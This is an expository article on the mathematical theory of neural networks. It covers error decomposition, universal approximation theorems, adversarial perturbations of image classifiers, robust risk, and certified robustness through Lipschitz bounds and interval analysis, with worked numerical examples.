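# The mathematical theory of neural network training and what it explains about robustness

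## Networks, training and two kinds of failure

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces another, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. A training procedure sets the parameters by starting from random values and changing them step by step until the network's answers on a collection of examples come close to the right ones.

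The mathematical theory of these networks has three main branches, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) is organised around them. Approximation theory concerns which functions a network can represent, optimisation theory concerns where training ends up, and statistical learning theory concerns how well the trained network predicts new data. Most of this work aims to explain why networks succeed, but trained networks also fail in two well-known ways. Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a network that does well on data like its training data may do badly on data from another source. Whether the theory explains these failures depends first on which quantities its theorems control.

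### Networks and gradient descent

The feedforward network is the basic kind. (Recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step of a sequence to the next, need their own theory.) A feedforward network alternates two operations. A linear map with an offset, $x \mapsto Wx+b$, forms weighted sums of the inputs, and an activation function then bends each sum separately. A very common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero: $\max(0,z)$. With one round of activations between two linear maps, a network with a single output has the formula

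$$f(x)=c+\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Each of the $m$ terms is a hidden unit, and $m$ is the network's width. Such a network is usually called a two-layer network because it has two linear maps. A deeper network feeds the outputs of one row of units into another row.

Here is a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$f(x)=\max(0,\,2x_1+x_2-1)\;-\;3\max(0,\,-x_1+x_2)\;-\;2.$$

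At the input $(2,1)$ the first unit computes $4+1-1=4$. The second computes $-2+1=-1$, which the ReLU turns into zero. The output is $4-0-2=2$.

Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is. A loss function $\ell(f(x),y)$ compares the output with the right answer $y$; the squared difference is one choice, and for classification one can simply count a mistake as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Suppose a probability distribution $P$ produces the pairs $(x,y)$. The risk of the network is its average loss over that distribution, and the empirical risk is its average loss over the $n$ training examples:

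$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad \hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The risk is what one would like to make small. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$, so training works on the empirical risk instead. Gradient descent collects all the parameters in a list $\theta$ and repeats the update

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla_\theta \hat R(\theta_k),$$

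where $\eta$ is a small step size and the gradient, which an algorithm called backpropagation computes efficiently, points in the direction of steepest increase. In practice most people use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. (This is also why training for classification uses a smooth loss: the count of mistakes has no useful gradient.)

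We can work through one step by hand, changing a single parameter. If the right answer at $(2,1)$ is 3, the network's output of 2 gives a squared error of 1. The derivative of that error with respect to the first unit's outgoing weight, now 1, is $2(2-3)\cdot 4=-8$. With $\eta=0.01$, the weight rises to 1.08, the output rises to 2.32 and the error falls to about 0.46. The derivative with respect to the second unit's outgoing weight is zero because that unit's output is zero.

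### Three errors, all of them averages

How far is a trained network from the best possible predictor? Write $f^*$ for the function with the lowest risk of all, $f_F$ for the best function that the chosen network design can represent, $\hat f$ for the representable function with the lowest empirical risk, and $\tilde f$ for the one at which training actually stopped. Then

$$R(\tilde f)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_F)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f)-R(\hat f)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

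*A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) defines the three errors in this way, averaged over training samples. The equation is an identity, since the middle terms cancel, but it is useful because each bracket has a different remedy. A larger network can lower the approximation error, more data the estimation error, and longer training the optimisation error. However, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) points out that with a fixed amount of computing, more accurate optimisation may mean using fewer examples or a simpler family of functions.

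Proofs often use a close relative of this identity. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, bound the expected excess risk by the approximation error, plus the gap in empirical risk that training leaves, plus twice the expected value of

$$\sup_{f\in F}\,|R(f)-\hat R(f)|.$$

For a function fixed in advance, the empirical risk is correct on average. But training selects a function because it does well on this particular sample, so a safe bound has to cover every function that training might have selected. The bound therefore uses the supremum, the largest gap over all representable functions.

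Every $R$ in these expressions is an average over $P$, which matters for both kinds of failure. Even the supremum is taken over networks, not inputs, and picks out the network whose average is most misleading. A theorem can therefore show that all three errors go to zero without constraining the network where $P$ puts no data.

A simplified version of an example in Petersen and Zech illustrates this. Suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, at points $(t,0)$ with $t$ between $-1$ and $1$ but never zero, and let the correct label everywhere in the plane be the sign of the first coordinate. The classifier that outputs the sign of $0.01x_1+x_2$ gets every data point right. Its risk is zero, and so are its approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. Moving the point $(1,0)$ to $(1,-0.02)$ leaves the correct label positive but changes the score from $0.01$ to $0.01-0.02=-0.01$,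 so the prediction flips. A shift of 0.02 up or down does the same to every other data point. The classifier also fails in the other way if new data come from the line $x_2=-0.5$, because it predicts "negative" everywhere on that line and misclassifies every positive point.

The training data in this example contain no information about the vertical direction. Many classifiers are perfect on the axis, and behavior off the axis depends on which one training produces.

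### Small chosen changes to the input

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the first kind of failure in deep image classifiers. They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. The exact search is hard, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. This method worked on every image they tried. They made AlexNet, which had won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, classify assorted photographs as "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

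Their tests on handwritten digits show how much these changes differ from random noise. A small network with two hidden layers had a test error of 1.54%. Chosen distortions averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, whereas random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. The distortions also carried over, to some extent, between networks. The group trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digits and scaled up the distortions made for one to a size of 0.1. The other network then misclassified 43% of the distorted test images, compared with 2.7% under random noise of that size. So the weakness cannot be just an accident of one training run or one sample.

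The problem also arose in computer security, where Battista Biggio and others had independently shown that an attacker could get past a trained classifier by altering its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), which Biggio co-wrote, recounts this work.

Current definitions are more exact than those in the early papers. An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input, chosen to make the network's answer wrong. The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed size of $\delta$ in a stated norm, usually the Euclidean norm or the largest change to any one pixel. The definition in Petersen and Zech also requires that the change leave the right answer the same, which excludes turning a picture of a panda into one of a wombat.

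Szegedy and colleagues thought that their finding appeared to contradict the networks' good performance on new data. They guessed that the bad inputs are extremely improbable and yet lie close to virtually every test image. Whatever one makes of the guess, there is no contradiction with low risk, because an average gives almost no weight to inputs that almost never occur. To capture the failure one has to change the quantity, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the following one their central object. The robust risk is the average of the worst loss within the radius:

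$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The robust risk is never smaller than the ordinary risk, since $\delta=0$ is an allowed perturbation. With a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the classifier in the plane has risk 0 and robust risk 1 at radius 0.02, the largest possible gap.

Adversarial training means minimising the robust risk, or in practice its average over the training examples. The inner part of each round attacks the current network by nudging each training input in the direction that raises the loss, pulling it back if it leaves the allowed radius, and repeating this several times. The outer part then takes an ordinary gradient descent step on the parameters, using the altered inputs with their original labels.

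The weak point is the inner search, which may miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. This is decent evidence that the search gets close to the highest loss that gradient methods can find, though they grant that isolated higher peaks may exist. Brau and colleagues point out that the procedure therefore minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so it comes with no guarantee. The same problem affects measurements of robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. An attack that misses a successful perturbation makes this share look too high, so values measured by attack are upper bounds.

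### A radius that no attack can beat

A guarantee needs some control over how fast the output can change. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the greatest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. The other ingredient is the margin, which is how far an example is from being misclassified, and there are two ways to measure it. In input distance, it is the distance to the nearest point where the answer changes. In output score, for a classifier that answers with the sign of $f(x)$ and labels $y=\pm1$, it is $y f(x)$. The score version means little by itself: multiply the last layer's parameters by ten and it grows tenfold, while every answer stays the same. Comparisons of score margins therefore fix the norm of the parameters. Dividing by $L$, which also grows tenfold, removes the problem as well, and the result is a safe radius:

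$$y f(x+\delta)\;\ge\;y f(x)-L\|\delta\|\;>\;0\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad \|\delta\|<\frac{y f(x)}{L}.$$

That line is the whole proof. With several classes, the score margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. A perturbation can raise one of these scores while lowering the other, and *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) shows that in the Euclidean norm the radius becomes the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$.

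The two-unit network from earlier shows how conservative the guarantee can be. As a classifier, it has a score margin of 2 at $(2,1)$ if the right class is positive. Its output is steepest where both units are active and the gradient is $(2,1)-3(-1,1)=(5,-2)$, so $L=\sqrt{29}\approx5.39$ and the safe radius is about 0.37. The nearest point where the output reaches zero is $(1.2,\,0.6)$, at a distance of 0.89.

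For a large network nobody knows $L$ exactly. A simple upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, where a linear map contributes its largest singular value (the most it can stretch any vector) and a ReLU contributes 1. In the small example this gives 7.28 in place of 5.39 and shrinks the safe radius to 0.27. Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds for the eight main layers of AlexNet. Each is between 2.75 and 11, but their product is about 790,000. With that constant, a lead of 10 in the scores would guarantee a safe Euclidean radius of less than 0.00001. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds rule out adversarial perturbations, but large ones do not prove that any exist.

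### Data from a changed source

Robust risk covers inputs close to those drawn from $P$. It is still an average over $P$, so it does not control a network's error when the data it receives in use come from a different distribution $Q$. Any such difference is called distribution shift. A joint distribution can be factored in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(x)P(y\mid x)=P(y)P(x\mid y)$, and the main types of shift differ in which factor changes.

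In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime photographs and then has to work at night. The move to the line $x_2=-0.5$ in the plane was also a covariate shift.

In label shift, the answers become more or less common, but each answer still goes with the same kinds of input. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and then used during an epidemic. Pneumonia still causes the same symptoms, but a patient who coughs is now more likely to have it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. In August, a coughing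 patient has pneumonia with a probability of about 0.9%. Once 10% of all patients have the disease, that probability is 50%. A network that correctly learned the August probability will greatly underestimate the probability during the epidemic.

Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of American names for soft drinks, which vary by region, so a label that is correct in one state is wrong in another. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to, because $P(y\mid x)$ is what a supervised model is trained to estimate. Even complete knowledge of the old source would not determine the new answers, whereas under covariate shift a network could in principle have learned the right answers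 for the new inputs from the old source, if the training data had been sufficient to determine them.

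## What universal approximation theorems prove about feedforward networks

Approximation theory shows that networks can represent robust functions whenever the classes lie some distance apart, so an inability to represent such functions cannot explain adversarial perturbations in that case. The theory's central results concern universal approximation, the property that networks of some family can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. Closeness is measured by the greatest difference between the network and the function anywhere in the region. The theorems bear on robustness because keeping this maximum small is a much stronger requirement than keeping the average difference over $P$ small.

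### Three theorems about two-layer networks

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the property for two-layer networks with a continuous sigmoidal activation $\sigma$, meaning one that tends to 1 as its input goes to $+\infty$ and to 0 as its input goes to $-\infty$. Take any continuous function $g$ on the unit cube and any tolerance $\eta>0$. Some width $m$ and some parameters then give

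$$\Big|\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)-g(x)\Big|<\eta\qquad\text{for every }x\in[0,1]^d.$$

There is no limit on $m$ or on the size of the parameters.

The proof is by contradiction. If the networks could not get close to some continuous function, then by standard theorems of functional analysis there would be a way to spread positive and negative weight over the cube, not zero everywhere, so that every possible hidden unit has a weighted integral of zero. As the parameters inside a unit are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the sigmoid approaches a step, equal to 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, so the total weight on each side of every plane must be zero. Cybenko showed that only the zero weighting has this property, which is a contradiction. The proof therefore shows that a network close to the function exists, but not how to construct it.

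In the same year, *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) allowed the activation to be any squashing function, which rises from 0 to 1 without ever decreasing but may jump. The paper's theorem covers all Borel measurable functions, including discontinuous functions and practically everything else that comes up in applications. A continuous network must be wrong somewhere near a jump, so closeness to a discontinuous function can only mean a small error outside a set of small probability.

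Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, found the exact condition. If the activation is piecewise continuous and bounded on every bounded interval, two-layer networks are universal approximators if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. This covers the ReLU, which grows without limit and so is not sigmoidal. (Two ReLUs do make a sigmoidal ramp, $\max(0,z)-\max(0,z-1)$, so the ReLU case also follows from Cybenko's theorem.)

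Polynomials fail for a simple reason. If $\sigma$ has degree $k$, every network of every width is a polynomial of degree at most $k$. For the other direction, suppose that $\sigma$ is smooth and that there is one input. The expression

$$\frac{\sigma((w+h)x+b)-\sigma(wx+b)}{h}$$

is a network with two hidden units. As $h$ shrinks, it approaches the derivative with respect to $w$, which is $x\,\sigma'(wx+b)$, and setting $w=0$ leaves a constant times $x$. Differentiating $k$ times gives a constant times $x^k$ in the same way, and some offset $b$ makes the constant nonzero because $\sigma$ is not a polynomial. Networks can therefore approximate every power of $x$, hence every polynomial, and hence, by a classical theorem of Weierstrass, every continuous function. Leshno and colleagues handle rough activations by smoothing them first, and several inputs by adding up functions that each vary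 in only one direction.

The offsets are necessary. Without them, a network with sine activations satisfies $f(-x)=-f(x)$, so it cannot approximate the cosine on $[-1,1]$.

### Building a ReLU network by hand

For ReLU networks with one input there is a much more concrete proof. Choose points $x_0<x_1<\dots<x_m$ across the interval and join the values of $g$ at these points by straight lines. Let $s_j$ be the slope of the line from $x_j$ to $x_{j+1}$. The network

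$$f(x)=g(x_0)+s_0\max(0,x-x_0)+\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}(s_j-s_{j-1})\max(0,x-x_j)$$

follows these lines exactly, because each hidden unit switches on at one point and changes the slope by the right amount.

Take $g(x)=x^2$ on $[0,1]$ with points at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The four slopes are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, so

$$f(x)=0.25\max(0,x)+0.5\max(0,x-0.25)+0.5\max(0,x-0.5)+0.5\max(0,x-0.75).$$

At $x=0.6$ the network gives $0.15+0.175+0.05=0.375$, and the correct value is 0.36. The greatest error is $1/64$, or about 0.016, and occurs halfway between neighbouring points. With $m$ equal pieces, the greatest error is $1/(4m^2)$.

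The same construction works for any continuous $g$. On a bounded closed interval, a continuous function changes by at most $\eta$ over any distance shorter than some $h>0$. Between two neighboring points, $f(x)$ is a weighted average of the values of $g$ at those points. If the points are less than $h$ apart, both values are within $\eta$ of $g(x)$, so $f(x)$ is too.

### The cost of many inputs

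Extending this grid to $d$ inputs, with four pieces per input, takes $4^d$ cells. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, where $d=784$, that is about $10^{472}$. No other design can do much better for general smooth functions. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok, 2020) reviews the known bounds for functions whose derivatives up to order $n$ are at most about 1 in size. With a suitable smooth activation, a two-layer network needs a width of at most order $\eta^{-d/n}$ to reach error $\eta$. For any continuous activation, some of these functions need a width of at least order $\eta^{-(d-1)/n}$. With $n=2$ and $\eta=0.1$, the upper bound is about 10 for two inputs and $10^{10}$ for twenty, ignoring constant factors. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

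The statistician Andrew Barron found in 1993 a large class of functions that escape it. The Fourier transform $\hat g$ describes a function as a combination of waves, and Barron's condition is that the total amount of wave, weighted by frequency, be finite:

$$C_g=\int |\xi|\,|\hat g(\xi)|\,d\xi<\infty.$$

A two-layer sigmoidal network of width $m$ can then achieve a mean squared error of order $C_g^2/m$, whatever the number of inputs. At this rate, halving the root-mean-square error requires four times as many units.

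The rate comes from random sampling, as does the rate at which opinion polls become more accurate when more people are polled. A function that meets the condition is, up to a constant, an average over an infinite collection of hidden units, each with an output of size at most about $C_g$. If we draw $m$ units at random from this collection and average them, the expected squared error at each input is at most about $C_g^2/m$, as for any average of $m$ independent draws. At least one set of $m$ units must do as well as the expectation, and those units form the network. Gühring and colleagues give a slightly sharper version in which the width is of order $\eta^{-2d/(d+1)}$, where $2d/(d+1)$ never exceeds 2.

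The constant $C_g$ in Barron's rate may itself grow exponentially with $d$, and the error bound then still depends exponentially on dimension. In this form, the theorem also bounds only the mean squared error, so the network may still be badly wrong in a small part of the region.

### What depth adds

A third way to save units is to stack them in layers. The tent function $T(x)=\min(2x,\,2-2x)$ on $[0,1]$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two ReLU units compute it, since $T(x)=2\max(0,x)-4\max(0,x-\tfrac12)$. Applying $T$ twice gives two teeth, three times gives four, and ten times gives a sawtooth of 512 teeth with 1,024 straight pieces. A deep network can compute this sawtooth with 20 hidden units, two for each application of $T$, whereas a two-layer network needs at least 1,023 because each of its units can change the slope at only one point.

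These sawteeth are useful for building smooth functions as well. Write $T_k$ for $T$ applied $k$ times. Dmitry Yarotsky, whose construction Gühring and colleagues describe, used the identity

$$x^2=x-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{T_k(x)}{4^k}\qquad\text{for }x\in[0,1].$$

Stopping after two terms gives the four-piece approximation above, which equals $0.6-0.8/4-0.4/16=0.375$ at $x=0.6$. Each further term divides the greatest error by four, so ten terms leave an error of about $2\times10^{-7}$. Networks that approximate squares can also approximate products, because $xy=\tfrac12\big((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\big)$, and therefore polynomials, which approximate any smooth function locally. But Yarotsky's networks need a separate polynomial for each of about $\eta^{-d/n}$ patches of the region, so the curse of dimensionality remains.

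Deep networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality when the target function has a matching structure. Suppose a function of eight inputs combines them in pairs, then combines the four results in pairs, then combines the last two, with a Lipschitz function at each of the seven junctions. Gühring and colleagues report that a deep ReLU network needs on the order of $7\eta^{-2}$ parameters for this function, whereas two-layer ReLU networks in general need $\eta^{-8}$. At $\eta=0.1$ the figures are 700 and 100 million, again ignoring constants. Many researchers find it plausible that natural images have this kind of structure, because nearby pixels form edges and edges form objects, but this is an empirical question.

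After ten applications, the sawtooth's slope is 1,024, so moving the input by about 0.001 can take the output from 0 to 1. Depth therefore lets a network represent extremely sensitive functions with few units, though this alone does not mean that training will produce them.

### Robust networks exist for separated classes

Let $A$ and $B$ be bounded closed sets containing the inputs of two classes, and suppose that every point of $A$ is at least $2r$ from every point of $B$. Define

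$$h(x)=\operatorname{dist}(x,B)-\operatorname{dist}(x,A),$$

where $\operatorname{dist}$ is the distance to the nearest point of the set. This function is continuous, positive nearer to $A$ and negative nearer to $B$. Now perturb a point $x$ of $A$ by $\delta$. The result is at most $\|\delta\|$ from $A$ and at least $2r-\|\delta\|$ from $B$, so $h(x+\delta)\ge 2r-2\|\delta\|$. By universal approximation, there is a network $f$ within $\eta$ of $h$ at every point within distance $r$ of the data. Hence

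$$f(x+\delta)\;\ge\;2r-2\|\delta\|-\eta\;>\;0\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad\|\delta\|<r-\frac{\eta}{2}.$$

The same argument with the signs reversed works for $B$. If $r=1$ and $\eta=0.2$, the network gives the right answer under every perturbation smaller than 0.9.

No classifier could do much better. If two points of opposite classes are exactly $2r$ apart, a classifier assigns the point halfway between them a single label, which is wrong for one of the two. So no classifier can be robust at radius $r$ for both, and networks can get arbitrarily close to this limit. Any finite training set satisfies the separation assumption for some $r$, provided that no input appears under two different labels, although $r$ may be small and new data may lie closer together.

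Cybenko used a similar construction in 1989. For a closed set $D$, he took a function that equals 1 on $D$ and falls to 0 at a distance of $\varepsilon$ from it. A network within $\tfrac12$ of this function correctly classifies every point in $D$ and every point at least $\varepsilon$ away.

The existence theorem does not imply that training tends to produce such a network. In the earlier example of data on the horizontal axis of a plane, suppose every data point is at least 0.5 from the origin, so that the best possible radius is 0.5. A two-layer ReLU network can represent both the classifier $x_1$, which achieves this radius, and the classifier $0.01x_1+x_2$, which has a radius of only 0.005 at the point $(0.5,0)$.

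### What closeness leaves open

Leshno and colleagues state that their paper does not concern learning, and the same is true of the other approximation theorems. The theorems also bound the network's error only inside the chosen region. The four-unit approximation to $x^2$ is accurate to 0.016 on $[0,1]$, but it gives 4.5 instead of 9 at $x=3$ and 0 instead of 1 at $x=-1$. A larger region would have covered these points, but the region has to be chosen before the network, and data from a changed source may fall outside it.

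Even inside the region, an approximation can be close to a function in value and still be much steeper. Adding $\eta\sin(x/\eta^2)$ to a function changes its values by at most $\eta$ but its slope by as much as $1/\eta$. This can make a robustness proof based on the Lipschitz constant much weaker, though the argument for separated classes still holds because it never used the slope. For example, put one class at $-1$ and the other at $1$ on a line, so that $r=1$ and $h$ has slope 2 between them. Adding the sine term with $\eta=0.01$ leaves a true radius of at least 0.995. But the Lipschitz constant rises from 2 to 102, and the safe radius, which is the score margin divided by this constant, falls to about 0.02.

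Hornik (1991) proved that networks with sufficiently smooth activations can approximate a function and its derivatives at the same time. Matching the derivatives may require more parameters, however. In the bounds for deep ReLU networks that Gühring and colleagues collect, matching the first derivatives as well as the values raises the number of parameters from about $\eta^{-d/n}$ to about $\eta^{-d/(n-1)}$, which squares it when $n=2$.

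The most serious gap lies between the greatest error and the average error. If the loss changes by at most $\Lambda$ times the change in the output, then

$$R(f)-R(f^*)\;\le\;\Lambda\,\sup_x|f(x)-f^*(x)|,$$

so a small greatest error guarantees a small approximation error. The converse is false, and training works on an average. Suppose that a network equals $h$ except for a downward spike of height 5 and width $10^{-8}$ at every multiple of 0.01. The spikes occupy a millionth of the line, and if the data are spread smoothly along it, the average error is about $2.5\times10^{-6}$. Yet every point of the positive class that lies inside a wide interval is within 0.005 of an input that the network gets wrong. Cybenko's own theorem about arbitrary decision regions has the same limitation. It makes the total volume of misclassified points as small as desired, but, as he noted, it does not guarantee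 their location. With many inputs the spikes need not even be numerous, since a single region of tiny volume can lie close to most of the data.

### Proving robustness with intervals

A network may be robust without anyone being able to show it. Checking every perturbation exactly is an NP-hard problem for ReLU networks, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Interval analysis is a cheap substitute. It replaces each input by the interval of values that a perturbation could give it, and pushes the intervals through the network with the rules

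$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\,b+d],\qquad -[a,b]=[-b,-a],\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}([a,b])=[\mathrm{ReLU}(a),\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b)].$$

The final interval always contains every output the network can produce. If it lies entirely above zero, no allowed perturbation can flip a positive answer, so the calculation is a certificate of robustness.

The interval may be much too wide. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ always outputs zero, but for $x$ in $[0,1]$ the rules give $[0,1]-[0,1]=[-1,1]$, because they bound each term separately even though both depend on the same $x$.

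The same thing happens in the two-unit network from earlier, $\max(0,2x_1+x_2-1)-3\max(0,-x_1+x_2)-2$, at the input $(2,1)$. If each input changes by up to 0.3, the first unit lies in $[3.1,\,4.9]$ and the second stays at zero. The output then lies in $[1.1,\,2.9]$, which certifies that it stays positive. For changes of up to 0.6, the first unit lies in $[2.2,\,5.8]$ and the second in $[0,\,0.2]$, so the output interval is $[-0.4,\,3.8]$. This interval includes negative values, so the certificate fails, even though the true minimum is 0.2 and the answer never changes. The bound of $-0.4$ is too low because it combines the first unit's value at $x_2=0.4$ with the second unit's value at $x_2=1.6$, and no single input produces both.

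### Approximation theorems with certificates

Networks that compute the same function can give different intervals, some tighter than others. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for every continuous $g$ on a bounded closed region and every $\eta>0$, there is a ReLU network such that, for every box of inputs in the region, interval analysis gives the true minimum and maximum of $g$ over the box to within $\eta$. The ordinary universal approximation theorem is the special case in which each box is a single point.

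Their construction cuts the range of $g$ into slices of height $\eta/2$ and builds a network for each. Each network is a sum of bumps on a fine grid, clipped so that both its output and its interval stay between 0 and 1. For a given box, most slices lie well below or well above all the values $g$ takes on the box, and interval analysis is exact for these. It can lose precision only on two slices near the minimum and two near the maximum, so each end of the interval is off by at most $\eta$.

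Applied to $h$, the theorem strengthens the result for separated classes. If distance is measured by the largest change to any input coordinate, the allowed perturbations form a box. Over a box of radius $\varepsilon$ around a point of $A$, the minimum of $h$ is at least $2r-2\varepsilon$, so the interval lies above zero whenever $\varepsilon<r-\eta/2$. With $r=1$ and $\eta=0.2$, there is a network that a simple calculation proves robust at every radius below 0.9.

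Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to nearly every activation in use, including the sigmoid. They also studied how hard it is to build such a network. Suppose a network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to find the ends of its range to within $\eta$. For $\eta\ge\tfrac12$ the task is trivial, because $\tfrac12$ is always an acceptable answer for both ends. For $\eta<\tfrac12$ it is strictly harder than the NP-complete problems, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. Part of the reason is that networks can imitate logical formulas. For example, a steep unit that switches on when $X+Y$ exceeds 1.5 computes "X and Y". The top of such a network's range is near 1 if some assignment makes the formula true and near 0 otherwise, so even a rough estimate of the range would show whether such an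 assignment exists.

Therefore, no efficient general method can turn a given network into one with tight intervals, because a single pass of interval analysis would then solve the hard problem. Wang and colleagues conclude that constructing a provably robust network is hard even when the starting network is robust. However, this is a worst-case result based on functions that encode logical puzzles, so it does not show that the task is hard for photographs.

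Another approach is to limit the Lipschitz constant during training by keeping each layer's constant at or below 1. Todd Huster showed that ReLU networks under this restriction cannot represent $|x|$. To represent $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, the output layer has to add two units, which gives it a constant of 2 when distance is measured by the largest change to any coordinate. In *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019) later replaced the ReLU with FullSort, which sorts all the values in a layer. Sorting never increases the distance between two lists of values, and it lets the network compute $|x|$ as the larger of $x$ and $-x$. They proved that three-layer networks of this kind can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 while keeping the constant at 1.

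This solves the problem shown by the sine wiggle. The function $h/2$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and is at least $r$ on the class $A$. For $r=1$, a FullSort network within 0.1 of $h/2$ has a score margin of at least 0.9 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the safe-radius formula gives 0.9.

All of these theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, which can break the constructions. For example, one part of Baader and colleagues' network computes the smaller of two numbers, and in floating-point arithmetic it can return 0 when the numbers are 1 and a tiny positive number. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a network for rounded arithmetic and proved a stronger result than the one for real numbers. For any function, continuous or not, some floating-point network has intervals that exactly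 match the range of the rounded function on every box of inputs between $-1$ and 1. This holds even when the activation is the identity function, because rounding errors make the network nonlinear.

Exactness is possible because a computer has only finitely many floating-point numbers, so the network has to reproduce a finite, though very large, table. Therefore, for every robust classifier, there is a network with the same predictions whose robustness interval analysis can prove. Hwang and colleagues report that in practice, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ordinary networks reach over 99% accuracy but the best provably robust ones reach less than 63%. If a robust and accurate classifier exists for these photographs, the lower accuracy cannot be due to networks being unable to represent it. It could be due to the size of the networks, the amount of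 data or the training method.

### Limits of interval analysis

Two years after their positive theorem, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a negative one in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. It concerns three points on a line, with $-2$ and $2$ in the negative class and $0$ in the positive class. The best possible radius is 1, but no ReLU network has certificates from interval analysis at all three points for every radius below 1.

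The simplest classifier for these points shows the difficulty. The network $1-\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ equals $1-|x|$ and is correct at every radius below 1. For $x$ in $[-a,a]$, however, interval analysis gives each ReLU the interval $[0,a]$ and the output the interval $[1-2a,\,1]$, so the certificate at 0 fails when $a \geq 0.5$. Other networks can be certified at larger radii, but none can be certified at every radius below 1. A network with all the certificates would be positive between $-1$ and $1$ and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be zero at both $-1$ and $1$. Mirman and colleagues proved that whenever a ReLU network sends two different inputs to the same output, the interval bound for some interval strictly between them includes that output. The bound for some interval inside $(-1,1)$ would therefore include zero, and the certificate for some radius below 1 would fail.

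This is compatible with the 2019 theorem. One network has certificates at radius 0.9, another at 0.99 and a third at 0.999, but no single network has them at all radii below 1. Mirman and colleagues propose that their result explains the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. This seems too strong for the three-point theorem, because experiments test a fixed radius, and a suitable network exists for any fixed radius below half the distance between the classes.

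Their second theorem does apply at a fixed radius, but only to two-layer networks. It concerns a row of points of alternating class, spaced 2 apart. For any radius $\alpha\le1$, no two-layer ReLU network has certificates for $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ or more such points. At $\alpha=0.1$, certificates are impossible for 25 or more points, although for any number of points some two-layer network is robust at every radius below 1. Such a network has to zigzag, which it does by adding units whose slopes nearly cancel. If the units switch on from left to right, the absolute values of the active slopes add up to about $2k$ by the $k$-th point, while the actual slope is only $1$ or $-1$. Interval analysis adds the absolute values, so it doesn't account for the cancellation. A second hidden layer is enough to remove this obstacle, because Wang and colleagues' theorem needs only two hidden layers,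 as Mirman and colleagues note.

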